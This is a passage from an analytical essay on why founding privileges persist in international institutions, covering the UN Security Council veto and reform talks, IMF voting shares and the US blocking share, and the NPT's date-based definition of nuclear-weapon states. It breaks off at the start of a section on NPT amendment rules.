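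The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of the Council's early practice, lists the agenda, adjournments and the conduct of business among procedural matters. In July 1946 the Council voted nine to one to invite Canada to join a discussion on atomic energy. The Soviet Union cast the opposing vote, protesting that the matter was not procedural. Such disputes have died out, and James notes that the Council has not voted since 1959 on whether a question is procedural.

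The permanent members cast about 332 vetoes up to November 2026, according to an Infobae opinion article, *La cumbre entre Trump, Xi y Putin y la reforma* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 164 of these, the United States 95, the United Kingdom 32, China 23 and France 18. The count understates the veto's effect, because governments also withdraw proposals when they expect a veto.

An amendment under Article 108 needs the votes of 129 states in the General Assembly and then ratification by 129 states. The permanent members have a veto only at the ratification stage, so one that loses the Assembly vote can still block the amendment by never ratifying it.

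Suppose the Assembly adopted an amendment to abolish the veto. If four of the permanent members and all 188 other members ratified it, the fifth permanent member could still refuse, and all five would keep their vetoes. Changes proposed by a review conference under Article 109 need the same ratifications.

### Why the permanent members accepted the enlargement of 1965

The original Council had 11 members, six of them elected, and a decision needed seven votes. In 1963 the Assembly adopted an amendment that raised the number of elected members to ten and the required votes to nine. It came into force in 1965, after all five permanent members had ratified it.

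Hathaway and colleagues attribute this mainly to pressure from the many new states that joined the UN after decolonization and wanted to be represented. Agreeing was also fairly easy, because every permanent member kept its seat and veto, and the new Council members got only two-year terms. A permanent member that refused would have gained little and offended a large and growing part of the Assembly.

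The enlargement did take some power from the permanent members. Before it, when all five agreed, they needed the votes of two elected members to pass a resolution. Now they need four. The six elected members of the old Council could not reach the required seven votes by themselves, but nine of the ten elected members can now pass a resolution if no permanent member votes against it.

The amendment left the veto unchanged, and weakening it would have required the consent of the states that held it. A self-protecting veto therefore allows reform, but only reform that every holder will tolerate. Hathaway and colleagues think another increase in elected seats remains possible.

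### Why later plans failed

At a Council summit in 1992, Japan and Germany argued that their large contributions to the UN entitled them to permanent seats. The Assembly set up a working group the next year. According to Эксперт's *Реформа Совбеза ООН*, a Russian magazine article, diplomats jokingly call the resulting talks the UN's perpetual motion machine. The main proposals are hard to combine:

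- Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four, support each other's claims to permanent seats. India also insists that new permanent members must have the veto as long as anyone has it, as News India Times' *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates, Rejecting "Piecemeal" Veto Fixes* reports.
- Their regional rivals, who began as the "Coffee Club" and now call themselves Uniting for Consensus, want a Council of 27 with no new permanent members. Elected members would serve three to five years.
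- The African Union wants at least two permanent seats with the veto and five elected ones. Africa has three elected seats today, according to TASS's *Russian diplomat calls for taking into account Africa’s position while reforming UNSC*.
- The United States supports two permanent African seats, but without the veto.

Hosli and Dörfler give two reasons why the Security Council is hard to reform. The two-thirds threshold has become much harder to reach as the UN has grown, and the permanent members compare every plan with what they have now.

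Washington had publicly voiced some support for enlarging the Council, but an American diplomatic cable of 2007, which Hosli and Dörfler quote, said that enlargement would dilute American influence. The United States usually began discussions with six reliable votes, its own and those of five European members, so it needed only three more. The diplomats expected steady support from Japan and somewhat less from Germany. They thought Brazil, India and most African states were much less sympathetic to American positions on sanctions, human rights and the Middle East.

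A UN regional group needs allies, or a permanent member of its own, to stop an amendment. Hosli and Dörfler also treat the groups as veto players and write that nearly all of them can block a reform. But by their own figures the largest, the African group, has 28.2% of the members, or about 54 states, which is 11 fewer than the 65 needed to block. Even the Latin American and Western groups together fall just short. Still, no plan is likely to reach the required 129 votes if Africa or Asia is united against it.

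The veto probably explains only part of the failure. No state has a veto when the Assembly adopts an amendment, so a plan with broad support could pass there and then stall at ratification. If the permanent members were the only obstacle, we might expect at least one plan to have ended this way. Yet the Assembly did not vote on any of the plans discussed in 2005, when its members seemed close to a settlement. Some sponsors may have held back because they expected a permanent member to refuse to ratify. But even if all five promised to ratify whatever the Assembly adopted, the Group of Four and Uniting for Consensus would still disagree. Pakistan, for example, would still oppose a permanent seat for India.

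The veto adds to these divisions. According to Эксперт, the current permanent members could accept new ones as long as they alone kept the veto, but the candidates find this unacceptable. The Uniting for Consensus plan is closest to the successful 1963 amendment because it adds only elected seats, but it gives the Group of Four and the African Union the least of what they want.

The Group of Four's plan faces reasonable objections apart from rivalry. Parsi, in *There is No New World Order Without a Reformed UNSC*, describes an AI simulation that he and Zach Paikin ran of the Council's next five decades. In the simulation, the plan raised veto use by more than 60% and the average time to decide on a resolution from 28.5 to 42.1 days. The exact numbers deserve little weight, since they come from a long-range simulation by people arguing for a plan of their own. But the increases are believable,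 because each new veto holder is one more state that can block a resolution.

Parsi and Paikin would give more states a veto but allow vetoes to be overridden. A state casting a veto might need one or two other Council members to vote with it; otherwise, two thirds of the Assembly could overturn the veto. In 1945, Evatt similarly suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion. The five permanent members would have to ratify Parsi and Paikin's proposal too.

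### The talks in late 2026

The Assembly holds its talks on Security Council reform in a forum called the intergovernmental negotiations, which India says has produced nothing concrete in 17 years. On 28 July 2026 the Assembly carried the talks over to its next session, which China welcomed (Xinhua (2026), in *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform*). In September Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's outgoing president, said that governments had put forward different options for the first time, but she conceded that agreement among the five permanent members was "not really realistic" (Louis (2026), in *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform*).

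Governments still disagree about whether to negotiate over a written text. India wants a text and deadlines. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Assembly on 22 October that it was too early for a text, a timetable or a single consolidated model, because members had not reached a clear consensus (Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026)). He also wants all the issues settled as one package. Consensus is a more demanding standard than the Charter's. Article 108 requires 129 states, including the five permanent members, to ratify an amendment, while a strict consensus rule would allow any of the 193 members to hold up the talks.

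Africa's claim has made the most progress. The Group of Four endorsed a permanent African seat in September (allAfrica's *Brazil, Germany, 2 Others Back Permanent African Seat On UN Security Council* (2026)), and Vladimir Putin said in October that Russia supported permanent African representation. The Assembly's new president, Khalilur Rahman, has taken up the cause and intends to lead the reform process, though his spokesperson would not say whether he planned to speed it up (Prokerala's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026)). These statements do not settle whether the African seats would come with a veto, or which countries would get them.

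Then, on 19 November, the leaders of three of the five permanent members, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin, met in Shenzhen and committed themselves to reforming the UN so that it could respond better to global challenges. The declaration's text in Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026) mentions the Security Council only to describe the three countries as permanent members. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Review Nepal's *Three Powers, One Table, Unfinished Wars* points out that Russia still opposes permanent seats for Germany and Japan. Infobae suspects that the reform will be an administrative reorganization that leaves the veto alone, and nothing in the declaration suggests otherwise.

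The list of permanent members meets the test for persistence more easily than the enemy state clauses do. It dates from the founding, the distribution of power it was based on has changed, and governments have formally proposed alternatives for decades. Russia's position on Germany and Japan is also direct evidence that change is being blocked, at least the change proposed by the Group of Four.

### What changed without an amendment

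The Council's rules have changed in practice more than their text suggests. Hathaway and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which a crisis exposes a problem, someone proposes a new reading of the Charter, governments argue until most of them accept it, and repeated use makes it normal. The permanent members don't have to ratify the new reading.

Article 27 requires a majority "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this means all five must vote in favour, and at least one early commentator assumed that an abstention would defeat a resolution. The Council instead came to treat only a vote against as a veto. In 1971 the International Court of Justice described this reading as generally accepted.

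The permanent members had been less willing to restrict themselves formally. In 1949 the Assembly recommended that they agree on when to use the veto. That October the Council's American president reported that they could not agree because the Soviet Union had not changed its position. Some governments described voluntary abstention as their response to such appeals. By abstaining, a permanent member can let a resolution pass without endorsing it, but it keeps its right to vote no.

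The Council extended the same reading to absence. When the Korean War began in 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting Council meetings to protest the exclusion of Communist China. The other members passed resolutions on the war in June and July. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began using the veto again.

In November 1950 the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. If a veto keeps the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the resolution lets the Assembly call an emergency special session and recommend measures, including military ones. States that want to act can then claim the support of most of the world. But the resolution did not give the Assembly the Council's power to issue decisions that members must carry out.

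The People's Republic of China and Russia took over the Chinese and Soviet seats, including the veto, and the number of permanent seats and their privileges stayed the same. India and Brazil cannot use these precedents to claim permanent seats, because both transfers settled who would continue an existing membership. Russia's actions in Georgia and Ukraine have led some people to reopen the argument over its succession.

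Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto to debate it. Liechtenstein proposed the rule. The Assembly had held 21 of these meetings by 26 October 2026, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis'* (2026). A permanent member that casts a veto now has to expect a public debate, but the debate can't overturn the veto.

India argues that the debates have failed to deter anyone. It counts 18 vetoes between April 2022 and 2024, compared with four in the two years before. The comparison is weak, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza gave the permanent members many more occasions to use the veto, and we don't know how often they would have used it without the debates. Hathaway and colleagues think that pressure from the Assembly's debates on Gaza probably helped two ceasefire resolutions through the Council, but that is also difficult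 to verify.

These changes made it easier for other states to act despite a veto, or gave veto holders a way to avoid using it, but none took the veto from a state that wanted to use it.

### Does the veto keep the great powers inside?

The usual defence of the veto is that the great powers would not stay in an organization that could coerce them, and that ordering military action against Russia or the United States might start a world war. None of the five permanent members has left the UN since 1945. The Soviet Union walked out of the Council in 1950 but came back within months, after seeing that the Council could act without it.

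The League of Nations complicates this argument. Japan had a veto there, used it, and left anyway. Germany also had a veto and left in 1933, and the United States never joined. A veto is evidently not enough to keep a great power in an organization if it sees other reasons to leave, but the negotiations of 1945 suggest that a veto may still be necessary.

A more basic objection is that keeping the great powers inside helps only if the organization can act on their behaviour. Russia stayed in the UN and vetoed action on its own invasion of Ukraine. The permanent members can also keep their seats while handling important matters elsewhere, and Parsi warns that a more deadlocked Council would encourage this. Defenders can reply that the UN at least remains a place where the powers meet and others can criticize them. This depends on the right to discuss disputes without a veto, a right the Soviet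 Union nearly blocked.

Even if the defence is right, it justifies much less veto power than the permanent members have. Evatt argued in 1945 that states which would have to do the fighting could reasonably demand a veto over it, but not over attempts to settle a dispute by talking. James similarly observes that NATO, a military alliance, admits new members only by unanimous agreement, while the Organization of American States, which has no military powers, began with a two-thirds rule.

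A great power that needs a veto over the use of force also needs to know that the other members cannot repeal it. Article 108 provides that assurance by requiring the consent of all five permanent members for every amendment, even one that would only delete outdated clauses about the Second World War. The founders could have provided the same assurance by requiring the consent of all five only for amendments that affect the veto.

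## A share of votes large enough to block: the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that are running short of foreign currency. Its most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so none of them can pass without American support. The United States has this power even though the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement of 1944, gives no state a veto by name.

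A blocking share is a share of weighted votes large enough to stop a decision that needs a special majority. At the IMF, any group of members with more than 15% of the votes has one, but only the United States has one by itself. Unlike a permanent seat on the Security Council, a blocking share can disappear without a change to the treaty, because a member's percentage falls when other members' votes grow faster. The American share has fallen a long way since 1944 but still exceeds 15%.

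### Quotas and votes

Every member has a quota, a sum of money that loosely reflects its place in the world economy. According to the preamble to principles the IMF (2026) published in April, a member's quota determines how much it must contribute, guides how much it can borrow, and determines its share when the IMF distributes Special Drawing Rights, a reserve asset that members can exchange for currency. The quota also determines most of the member's votes.

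The other 5.5% of votes are basic votes, which are divided equally among the 191 members, so each member gets about 0.03% of the total. The United States has about 17.43% of quotas, so it gets 17.43% of the 94.5% of votes that follow quotas, or 16.47% of all votes. Its basic votes bring the total to 16.5%.

Most IMF decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. A change in quotas needs 85% of all votes, and no member's quota can change without its consent. An amendment to the Articles needs 85% of the votes and three fifths of the members. The 85% rule also covers changes to itself, so members with more than 15% of the votes can block any attempt to remove their veto, much as the permanent members can under Article 108 of the UN Charter. Paulo Nogueira Batista, who used to represent Brazil on the IMF's board, wrote that "veto power is used to protect veto power" (quoted in Colodenco,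 Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, *A Challenging Imperative*, a 2025 Boston University report on IMF reform).

The members must review quotas at least every five years. They have completed 16 general reviews, nine of which led to an increase. Since 2008 a formula has guided them. As Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, in *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, set it out, it combines four measures of a country's economy:

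- Gross domestic product (GDP) counts for 50%.
- Openness, the country's current payments to and receipts from other countries, counts for 30%.
- Variability, meaning how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, counts for 15%.
- Official reserves count for 5%.

The formula then raises the combined score to the power of 0.95, which slightly favours small economies. If one country's score is 100 times another's, its calculated quota is only 79 times as large.

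Members negotiate the actual quotas, so the formula alone does not determine them. Members also usually apply the formula only to new quotas, so a review that creates none normally redistributes nothing.

### How the first quotas were set

The first quota formula was designed to produce a ranking that US officials had already chosen. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who devised it, described the process in a 1994 memoir. In April 1943 Harry Dexter White, who led the Treasury's planning for the IMF, asked him for a formula based on national income, gold and dollar holdings, and foreign trade. White left the weights to Mikesell but told him roughly what the results should be. The United States should get about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. The president had agreed to this order for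 the four main wartime allies. Mikesell wrote that he tried dozens of combinations of weights and trade figures, and took some liberties with the estimates, before he got most of what White wanted.

A memoir written half a century later is not the best evidence for what White said, but the quotas attached to the 1944 Articles follow the order that Mikesell describes. The United States got $2,750 million, Britain $1,300 million, the Soviet Union $1,200 million and China $550 million. France, which traded far more than China, got $450 million.

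The founding distribution was thus a political ranking with a formula to justify it. Later arguments about the formula have also been political, but more openly so. Colodenco and colleagues say they looked only for politically feasible formulas, meaning ones that would let the United States and the euro area keep their vetoes without giving China one. They also wanted a larger share for emerging and developing economies, especially the poorest. One formula that meets these criteria gives GDP a weight of 85% and variability 15%, and compresses the differences between countries more strongly. It would raise the quota share of emerging and developing economies other than China from 32.04% to 36.2%.

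This is a reasonable way to look for a reform that could pass. But a new formula is unlikely to settle what a fair distribution would be, because each government can work out the result of any formula before agreeing to it.

### How the majority rose as the American share fell

Under the original Articles, changing quotas or amending the Articles required four fifths of the votes. Any member with more than 20% of the votes could block either, and the United States had more than that.

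The first amendment to the Articles, in 1969, raised the majority to 85% for quota changes that result from a general review. This mainly benefited the six countries of the European Community, which had somewhat more than 15% of the votes between them and could now block such changes. The United States did not need this protection at the time. The second amendment, in 1978, also raised the majority for amending the Articles to 85%. By then the American share was falling toward 20%, and the usual explanation is that the United States accepted a smaller share in exchange for the higher threshold.

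Under the original threshold, the United States would have lost its veto decades ago, but IMF members changed the wording to preserve it. A researcher who only counted amendments would record the IMF as flexible on this point. The enemy state clauses in the UN Charter are the opposite case, because their practical importance changed while their wording stayed the same.

### What it would take to remove the veto

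Suppose the United States has 16.5 votes and the other members have 83.5. If the American votes stay fixed, the American share falls to 15% when the others reach 93.5 votes, 12% more than they have now, for a total of 110. The United States then loses its veto, because the other members have the 85% they need.

An increase of 12% is not large by the IMF's standards, since members agreed in 2023 to raise all quotas by 50%. But an increase for everyone except the United States would need 85% of the votes, so the United States could block it.

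The veto also protects the United States if it is slow to accept its own share of a general increase. If all the other members had accepted the 50% increase while the American quota stayed unchanged, the American share of votes would have dropped to about 12%. To prevent such shifts, the increase takes effect only after members with 85% of quotas have consented, so the other members have to wait for the United States.

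### Why basic votes shrank

The founders gave each member 250 basic votes, plus one vote for every $100,000 of its quota. The Articles listed quotas totaling $8.8 billion for 44 countries. Basic votes would have made up 11,000 of those countries' 99,000 votes, or 11%.

The Articles kept each member's basic votes at 250 while quotas grew. By the middle of the 2000s, basic votes had shrunk to about 2% of the total, even though the IMF had about four times as many members. The founders had given small countries this advantage as a fixed number of votes rather than a percentage, so they lost most of it without any government having to propose or vote for the change.

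An amendment agreed in 2008 and in force since 2011 roughly tripled the basic votes and fixed their share of the total at 5.5%, so quota increases no longer reduce it. The share has partly recovered but is still only half its original level.

Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques estimate that basic votes could rise to 14.3% of all votes without ending the American veto. At that level, the United States would get 17.43% of the remaining 85.7%, which is 14.94% of all votes. Its own basic votes would add 0.07 percentage points, for a total just above 15%.

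Such an increase in basic votes would help most developing countries, but China's share of votes would fall from 6.08% to about 5.6%, even though China is already the most obviously under-represented member. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques therefore suggest pairing more basic votes with a special quota increase for China.

### How much redistribution there has been since 1944

The quotas in the 1944 Articles make it possible to compare the votes that the founders planned with those of today.

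| Country | Planned share of votes, 1944 | Share of votes today |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 28.0% | 16.5% |
| United Kingdom | 13.4% | 4.0% |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| China | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| France | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| India | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Japan | not invited | 6.1% |
| Germany | not invited | 5.3% |

The combined voting share of the United States and the United Kingdom has halved, so shares can change considerably over eighty years. But the shares of Japan and Germany, which joined in 1952, add up to more than half of that loss. China has about the same share as in 1944, when a different government held its seat. India has a smaller share, although the India of 1944 included what are now Pakistan and Bangladesh.

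The countries that the IMF now classes as advanced economies would have had about 62% of the votes under the 1944 plan, and they have about 60% today. This comparison understates the change, because the Soviet Union signed the Articles but never joined. Without it, the advanced economies' share in 1944 would have been about 70%. So emerging and developing countries have gained about two to ten percentage points, depending on whether the baseline is the plan or the members that took part. Their share is now split among roughly 150 countries, up from about 30.

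### Votes and world output

Colodenco and colleagues compare votes with shares of world output, using IMF data from October 2024. They measure output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the same goods costing less in poorer countries.

| Members | Share of votes | Share of world output, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | just over 40% |
| Emerging and developing economies | 40% | 60% |
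| China | 6.08% | over 18% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 3.5% |

In the 1980s the advanced economies produced 65% of world output, so their votes matched their economic weight much better then than they do now. Colodenco and colleagues also point out that Germany's quota is as large as the quotas of all African countries combined.

Whether a country's share of votes matches its share of world output depends heavily on how output is measured. At market exchange rates, emerging and developing economies produce only about two fifths of world output, which is close to their share of votes. The United States produces about a quarter at market rates and about 15% at purchasing power parity, so it is under-represented by the first measure and slightly over-represented by the second. Purchasing power parity is better for comparing how much countries produce, while market rates are closer to what a country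 could contribute in foreign currency. The current formula uses a blend of 60% market rates and 40% purchasing power parity.

China produces more than a sixth of world output by either measure, so its case does not depend on which one is used. If members applied the current formula strictly to all quotas, China's share of votes would rise to 13.84% and the American share would fall to 13.99%, which would end the American veto.

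Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Central Asia would also lose votes, according to Colodenco and colleagues, because their economies have grown more slowly than China's. Emerging and developing economies therefore do not have a common interest in the formula. The veto is only one of the obstacles to changing it, as is also true of enlarging the Security Council.

### Three reviews, and the wait for Congress

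The fourteenth review, agreed in 2010, was the last to redistribute quotas. It doubled total quotas and moved about six percentage points of quota share to under-represented members, but left the American veto intact. The deal depended on an amendment to how members choose the IMF's Executive Board, and the United States could block that amendment. The American administration had negotiated and supported the deal, but Congress held it up for five years. According to the IMF, the amendment came into force on 26 January 2016, allowing members to begin paying for their new quotas.

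In the fifteenth review, the American government itself objected. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, said in April 2019 that he saw no need for an increase. Most members had supported a redistribution, according to *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors and often criticizes the IMF. They settled for an American proposal to extend the New Arrangements to Borrow, under which some members lend the IMF extra money. This left everyone's votes unchanged. Mark Sobel of the think tank OMFIF suspected that Washington wanted to avoid giving China more votes, but Mnuchin's stated reason was that the IMF did not need the money.

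The sixteenth review ended in December 2023 with the 50% increase. Every quota was to rise by the same proportion, so members' shares would not change. Colodenco and colleagues call an increase without any redistribution unprecedented in recent history. Members put off the argument over redistribution and asked the Executive Board to develop possible approaches, including a new formula, by June 2025.

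Congress has not approved even this increase, which would require little new money because the United States would mostly move funds it has already committed to the New Arrangements to Borrow. Lawder reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the spending bill Congress passed in March left the increase out, and that the administration requested it again in its budget for fiscal 2027. On 14 October Scott Bessent, the current Treasury secretary, said he was still working to get approval from Congress (IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*). Congress could still act before the end of the year, since its temporary funding for the government lasts only until 11 December, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

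Two days after Bessent's statement, the IMF's main steering committee met in Bangkok and urged members to complete their approvals as soon as possible (TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*). The committee's chair said that all members had agreed to the wording of its statement (The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*), so the United States joined a call for approval that was directed largely at its own Congress.

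A body that never takes part in the negotiations may therefore control a blocking share in practice. The American administration agreed to deals in 2010 and 2023, and Congress then delayed each one for years. Other governments can offer the Treasury concessions in return for its vote, but they have little to offer the members of Congress who decide what goes into a spending bill.

### The Diriyah Guiding Principles

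The work on redistribution was due in June 2025. Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025) notes that the members moved the deadline to spring 2026 and reduced the task to writing a set of principles. The result was the Diriyah Guiding Principles, named after a declaration of April 2025. The steering committee endorsed them on 17 April 2026 as a guide for the seventeenth review, which is due to end in 2028.

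The fifth of the eight principles is the most important for voting shares. Under it, quotas should "better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy", and the poorest members' shares should be protected. But members should also avoid "excessive change", upwards or downwards, in any member's share in a single review.

The principles do not define "excessive". Applying the current formula strictly would more than double China's share, which the other members are very unlikely to consider moderate. If they limited the change in any member's share to two percentage points per review, China would need four reviews to gain the remaining 7.8 points. If each review took five years, this would take until the 2040s, and by then China's economy might justify a different share.

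The limit on decreases may matter even more. Shares add up to 100%, so one member can gain only what others lose. If the poorest members keep their shares and the over-represented ones can lose only a little at a time, China and India can't gain much, however the members define an excessive increase.

Gradual change can be easier for members to accept. A larger quota also means a larger compulsory contribution, which a government may need time to finance, and a member that must consent to its own loss is more likely to accept a small one. The fourteenth review shows that a moderate redistribution can pass. But gradual change narrows the gap only if it happens regularly and faster than the world economy shifts, and members have not redistributed quota shares since the 2010 deal.

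Other parts of the text favour the existing arrangement. Under the fourth principle, reforms should be "widely acceptable" and discussions should stay in the IMF's own governing bodies, where votes are weighted. Colodenco and colleagues had advised developing countries to build support through the United Nations and the G20, a group of large economies. The sixth principle takes the Executive Board of 2025 as the baseline for any change to the Board. Under the eighth, members should carry out agreed reforms promptly. The United States had failed to do so when the committee endorsed the principle.

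China and the United States both want a new formula, but they disagree about what should come first. In Bangkok, Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, asked for early agreement on the formula, a clear timetable and a meaningful change in shares. Bessent agrees that shares should reflect members' positions in the world economy. But he said in April that any future quota review must start with whether the IMF needs more money, and in October that the IMF has enough. If members create new quotas only when the IMF needs money, and redistribute votes only when they create new quotas, then they would never redistribute votes while the IMF is well funded, even with a new formula.

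### Should votes follow contributions?

The main argument for weighted voting is that the members who provide the money should control it. If borrowers had a majority, they could vote themselves easier loans, and creditors would have good reason to contribute less or to lend through institutions they control. The United States has committed over $180 billion to the IMF, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*. The same argument helps explain why it has stayed in the IMF while leaving dozens of other international bodies.

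The principle that votes should follow contributions is a good argument for giving creditors many votes, but it does not support the present distribution. A member cannot get more votes just by offering to contribute more, because a larger quota needs approval from 85% of the total voting power. China has asked for a larger quota and would have to pay more if it got one, so anyone who accepts the principle should want to let it do so.

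Members also apply the principle selectively. Money they lend under the New Arrangements to Borrow carries no votes, and in the fifteenth review the United States preferred this kind of funding to an increase in quotas. The IMF can therefore rely on a member's money without giving that member more votes.

The creditors' interest is also strongest in decisions about loans, where their money is at risk. Those decisions need only an ordinary majority, while the 85% rule covers the distribution of votes and the text of the Articles. Creditors can reply that without the 85% rule, a majority of borrowers could change the voting shares first and the lending rules afterwards. This justifies some protection for creditors as a group. But the advanced economies have 60% of the votes, so together they could block changes even if the threshold were much lower. A threshold of 85% is needed only to let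 the United States block changes alone.

Colodenco and colleagues mention the more ambitious option of separating votes on governance from the other functions of quotas. At present, a country has to ask for a larger quota whether it needs to borrow more or wants more influence, so every technical question about loans and contributions becomes a dispute about power.

### The European managing director

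The managing director, who heads the IMF, has always been a European, while an American has by custom led the World Bank. No text requires either practice. The IMF's Executive Board can choose the managing director by a simple majority of votes, so members could end the European convention at the next appointment without amending anything. Theories that attribute persistence to amendment rules therefore have difficulty explaining why the convention has lasted.

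The convention that a European leads the IMF is not strictly a founding rule, since nobody wrote it into the Articles. But it dates from the first appointment in 1946, and governments have challenged it openly. In 2011 Agustín Carstens, the governor of Mexico's central bank, stood against Christine Lagarde of France and lost. In 2019 the European candidate, Kristalina Georgieva of Bulgaria, was 66, and the IMF's by-laws set an age limit of 65 for new managing directors. The members abolished the limit so that they could appoint her, changing a written rule while keeping the unwritten convention.

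Voting shares explain part of this. Emerging and developing economies have 40% of the votes, so they cannot elect a candidate without help from advanced economies. With the United States they would have more than 56%. The convention therefore depends on American support, which the United States has had a reason to give because European votes help keep an American at the head of the World Bank. The 85% rule protects the convention indirectly, by protecting the distribution of votes on which this bargain depends.

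The challengers have also been divided. In 2011, China, Russia and Brazil backed Lagarde, not Carstens. Global Times' *IMF proposes Chinese Vice Finance Minister Liao Min as deputy managing director* notes that a Chinese official has held one of the deputy managing director posts since that year. In October 2026, Georgieva proposed another Chinese official for the post. The second-highest post went to Bessent's former chief of staff in 2025. A government that has a senior post by custom has less reason to attack the custom that gives Europe the top one, though it would be speculation to say that China traded its vote for a post.

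The Diriyah Principles say that the selection of the managing director should "uphold" an open, merit-based and transparent procedure. This wording implies that such a procedure already exists, so European governments can accept it without giving anything up. Formally, the post is already open to candidates from any member country. Banning nationality as a criterion would not change much while the same governments have enough votes to choose a European every time and justify the choice on merit.

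## A class of states closed by date: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A country whose economy grows can at least hope for a larger share of votes at the IMF. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, instead made nuclear-weapon states a closed class, a legal category that no other country can now enter. Article IX(3) reserves the status for countries that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Every other country is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, however many warheads it has.

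The NPT has no governing body of its own. Three governments (the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia) act as depositaries, which keep the official documents and circulate notices. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate organization that dates from 1957, carries out inspections. The parties hold a review conference every five years, but it cannot change the text. The treaty therefore has no seats or voting shares to fight over, and its founders' main choice was how to define a nuclear-weapon state. It also has no standing council that could gradually give the text a new meaning, as the Security Council did when it stopped treating abstentions as vetoes.

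### How the negotiators arrived at the date

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, a secret Pentagon memorandum had just named eight countries that could probably build them within ten years, among them China, India, Israel and West Germany. The U.S. State Department's *Draft Position Paper* of 1964 warned that China could test a device at any time, and China did so on 16 October.

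In August 1965 the United States presented a draft treaty to an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva that it co-chaired with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union presented its own draft to the UN General Assembly in September. The two then argued for two years, mainly about whether the United States could share control of nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. They settled this between themselves, as the PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025) recounts, although the United States also had to bargain with its allies.

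The 1967 date was in the identical drafts that the two governments submitted on 24 August 1967. Timerbaev (1999), a former Soviet diplomat, explains in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that without a fixed date, a country could build nuclear weapons after the treaty came into force and so join the category of nuclear powers. He adds that the definition stayed the same in every later draft.

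The cutoff date had passed almost eight months before the drafts appeared. A future date would have given governments a reason to rush to test.

The definition covered the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. France and China took no part in the negotiations and disliked the result. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes a French embassy note complaining that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries". China called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign. France also refused, but promised to behave as if it had joined. Both joined in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature, and the definition still admitted them as nuclear-weapon states.

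These five countries are also the permanent members of the Security Council, but the NPT's founders did not copy the Council's list. In 1968 the government in Taiwan still held China's seat on the Council. It had no nuclear weapons, and the list of parties in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) shows that it signed the NPT on the first day. The two groups of governments have matched only since 1971, when the People's Republic took over the Chinese seat.

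### What each class has to do

| Subject | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | Must not transfer them to anyone, or help a non-nuclear state to get them | Must not make them, receive them or seek help in making them |
| Inspection (Article III) | No duty to accept it | Must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
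| Exports (Article III) | Must not supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear state without safeguards | Same duty |
| Peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) | Right to develop and use it | Same right |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must negotiate on it in good faith | Same duty |

Safeguards are inspections and accounting checks meant to show whether a country is diverting material to weapons. The non-nuclear states have precise duties, and inspectors check that they meet them. In return, these states got a promise of disarmament negotiations, with no deadline. NTI's *Understanding the Text of the Treaty* points out that Article VI does not oblige anyone to complete the negotiations. The article applies to all parties, not just those with weapons.

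The UN General Assembly had asked in 1965 for an "acceptable balance" between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Many non-nuclear states thought this should include a promise to protect them against nuclear attack, or at least not to attack them. According to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), the nuclear powers replied that the subject was too complicated for the treaty. They offered a separate Security Council resolution instead, which passed in June 1968 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions, including France, India and Pakistan.

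Even close American allies objected to the unequal inspections. A secret history of the talks, since released by the U.S. State Department (2018), records that the West German and Italian ambassadors to NATO called the Soviet safeguards proposal discriminatory in September 1967. Canada had made the same objection, but was prepared to reconsider because the Soviet Union would clearly never accept inspectors. In return, Canada wanted the United States and the United Kingdom to accept safeguards on their own peaceful nuclear activities. Both governments offered to do this, but voluntarily, so the duties in the treaty remained unequal.

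### An amendment rule with about 35 vetoes

Changing the 1967 date would require an amendment under Article VIII, which has five steps:

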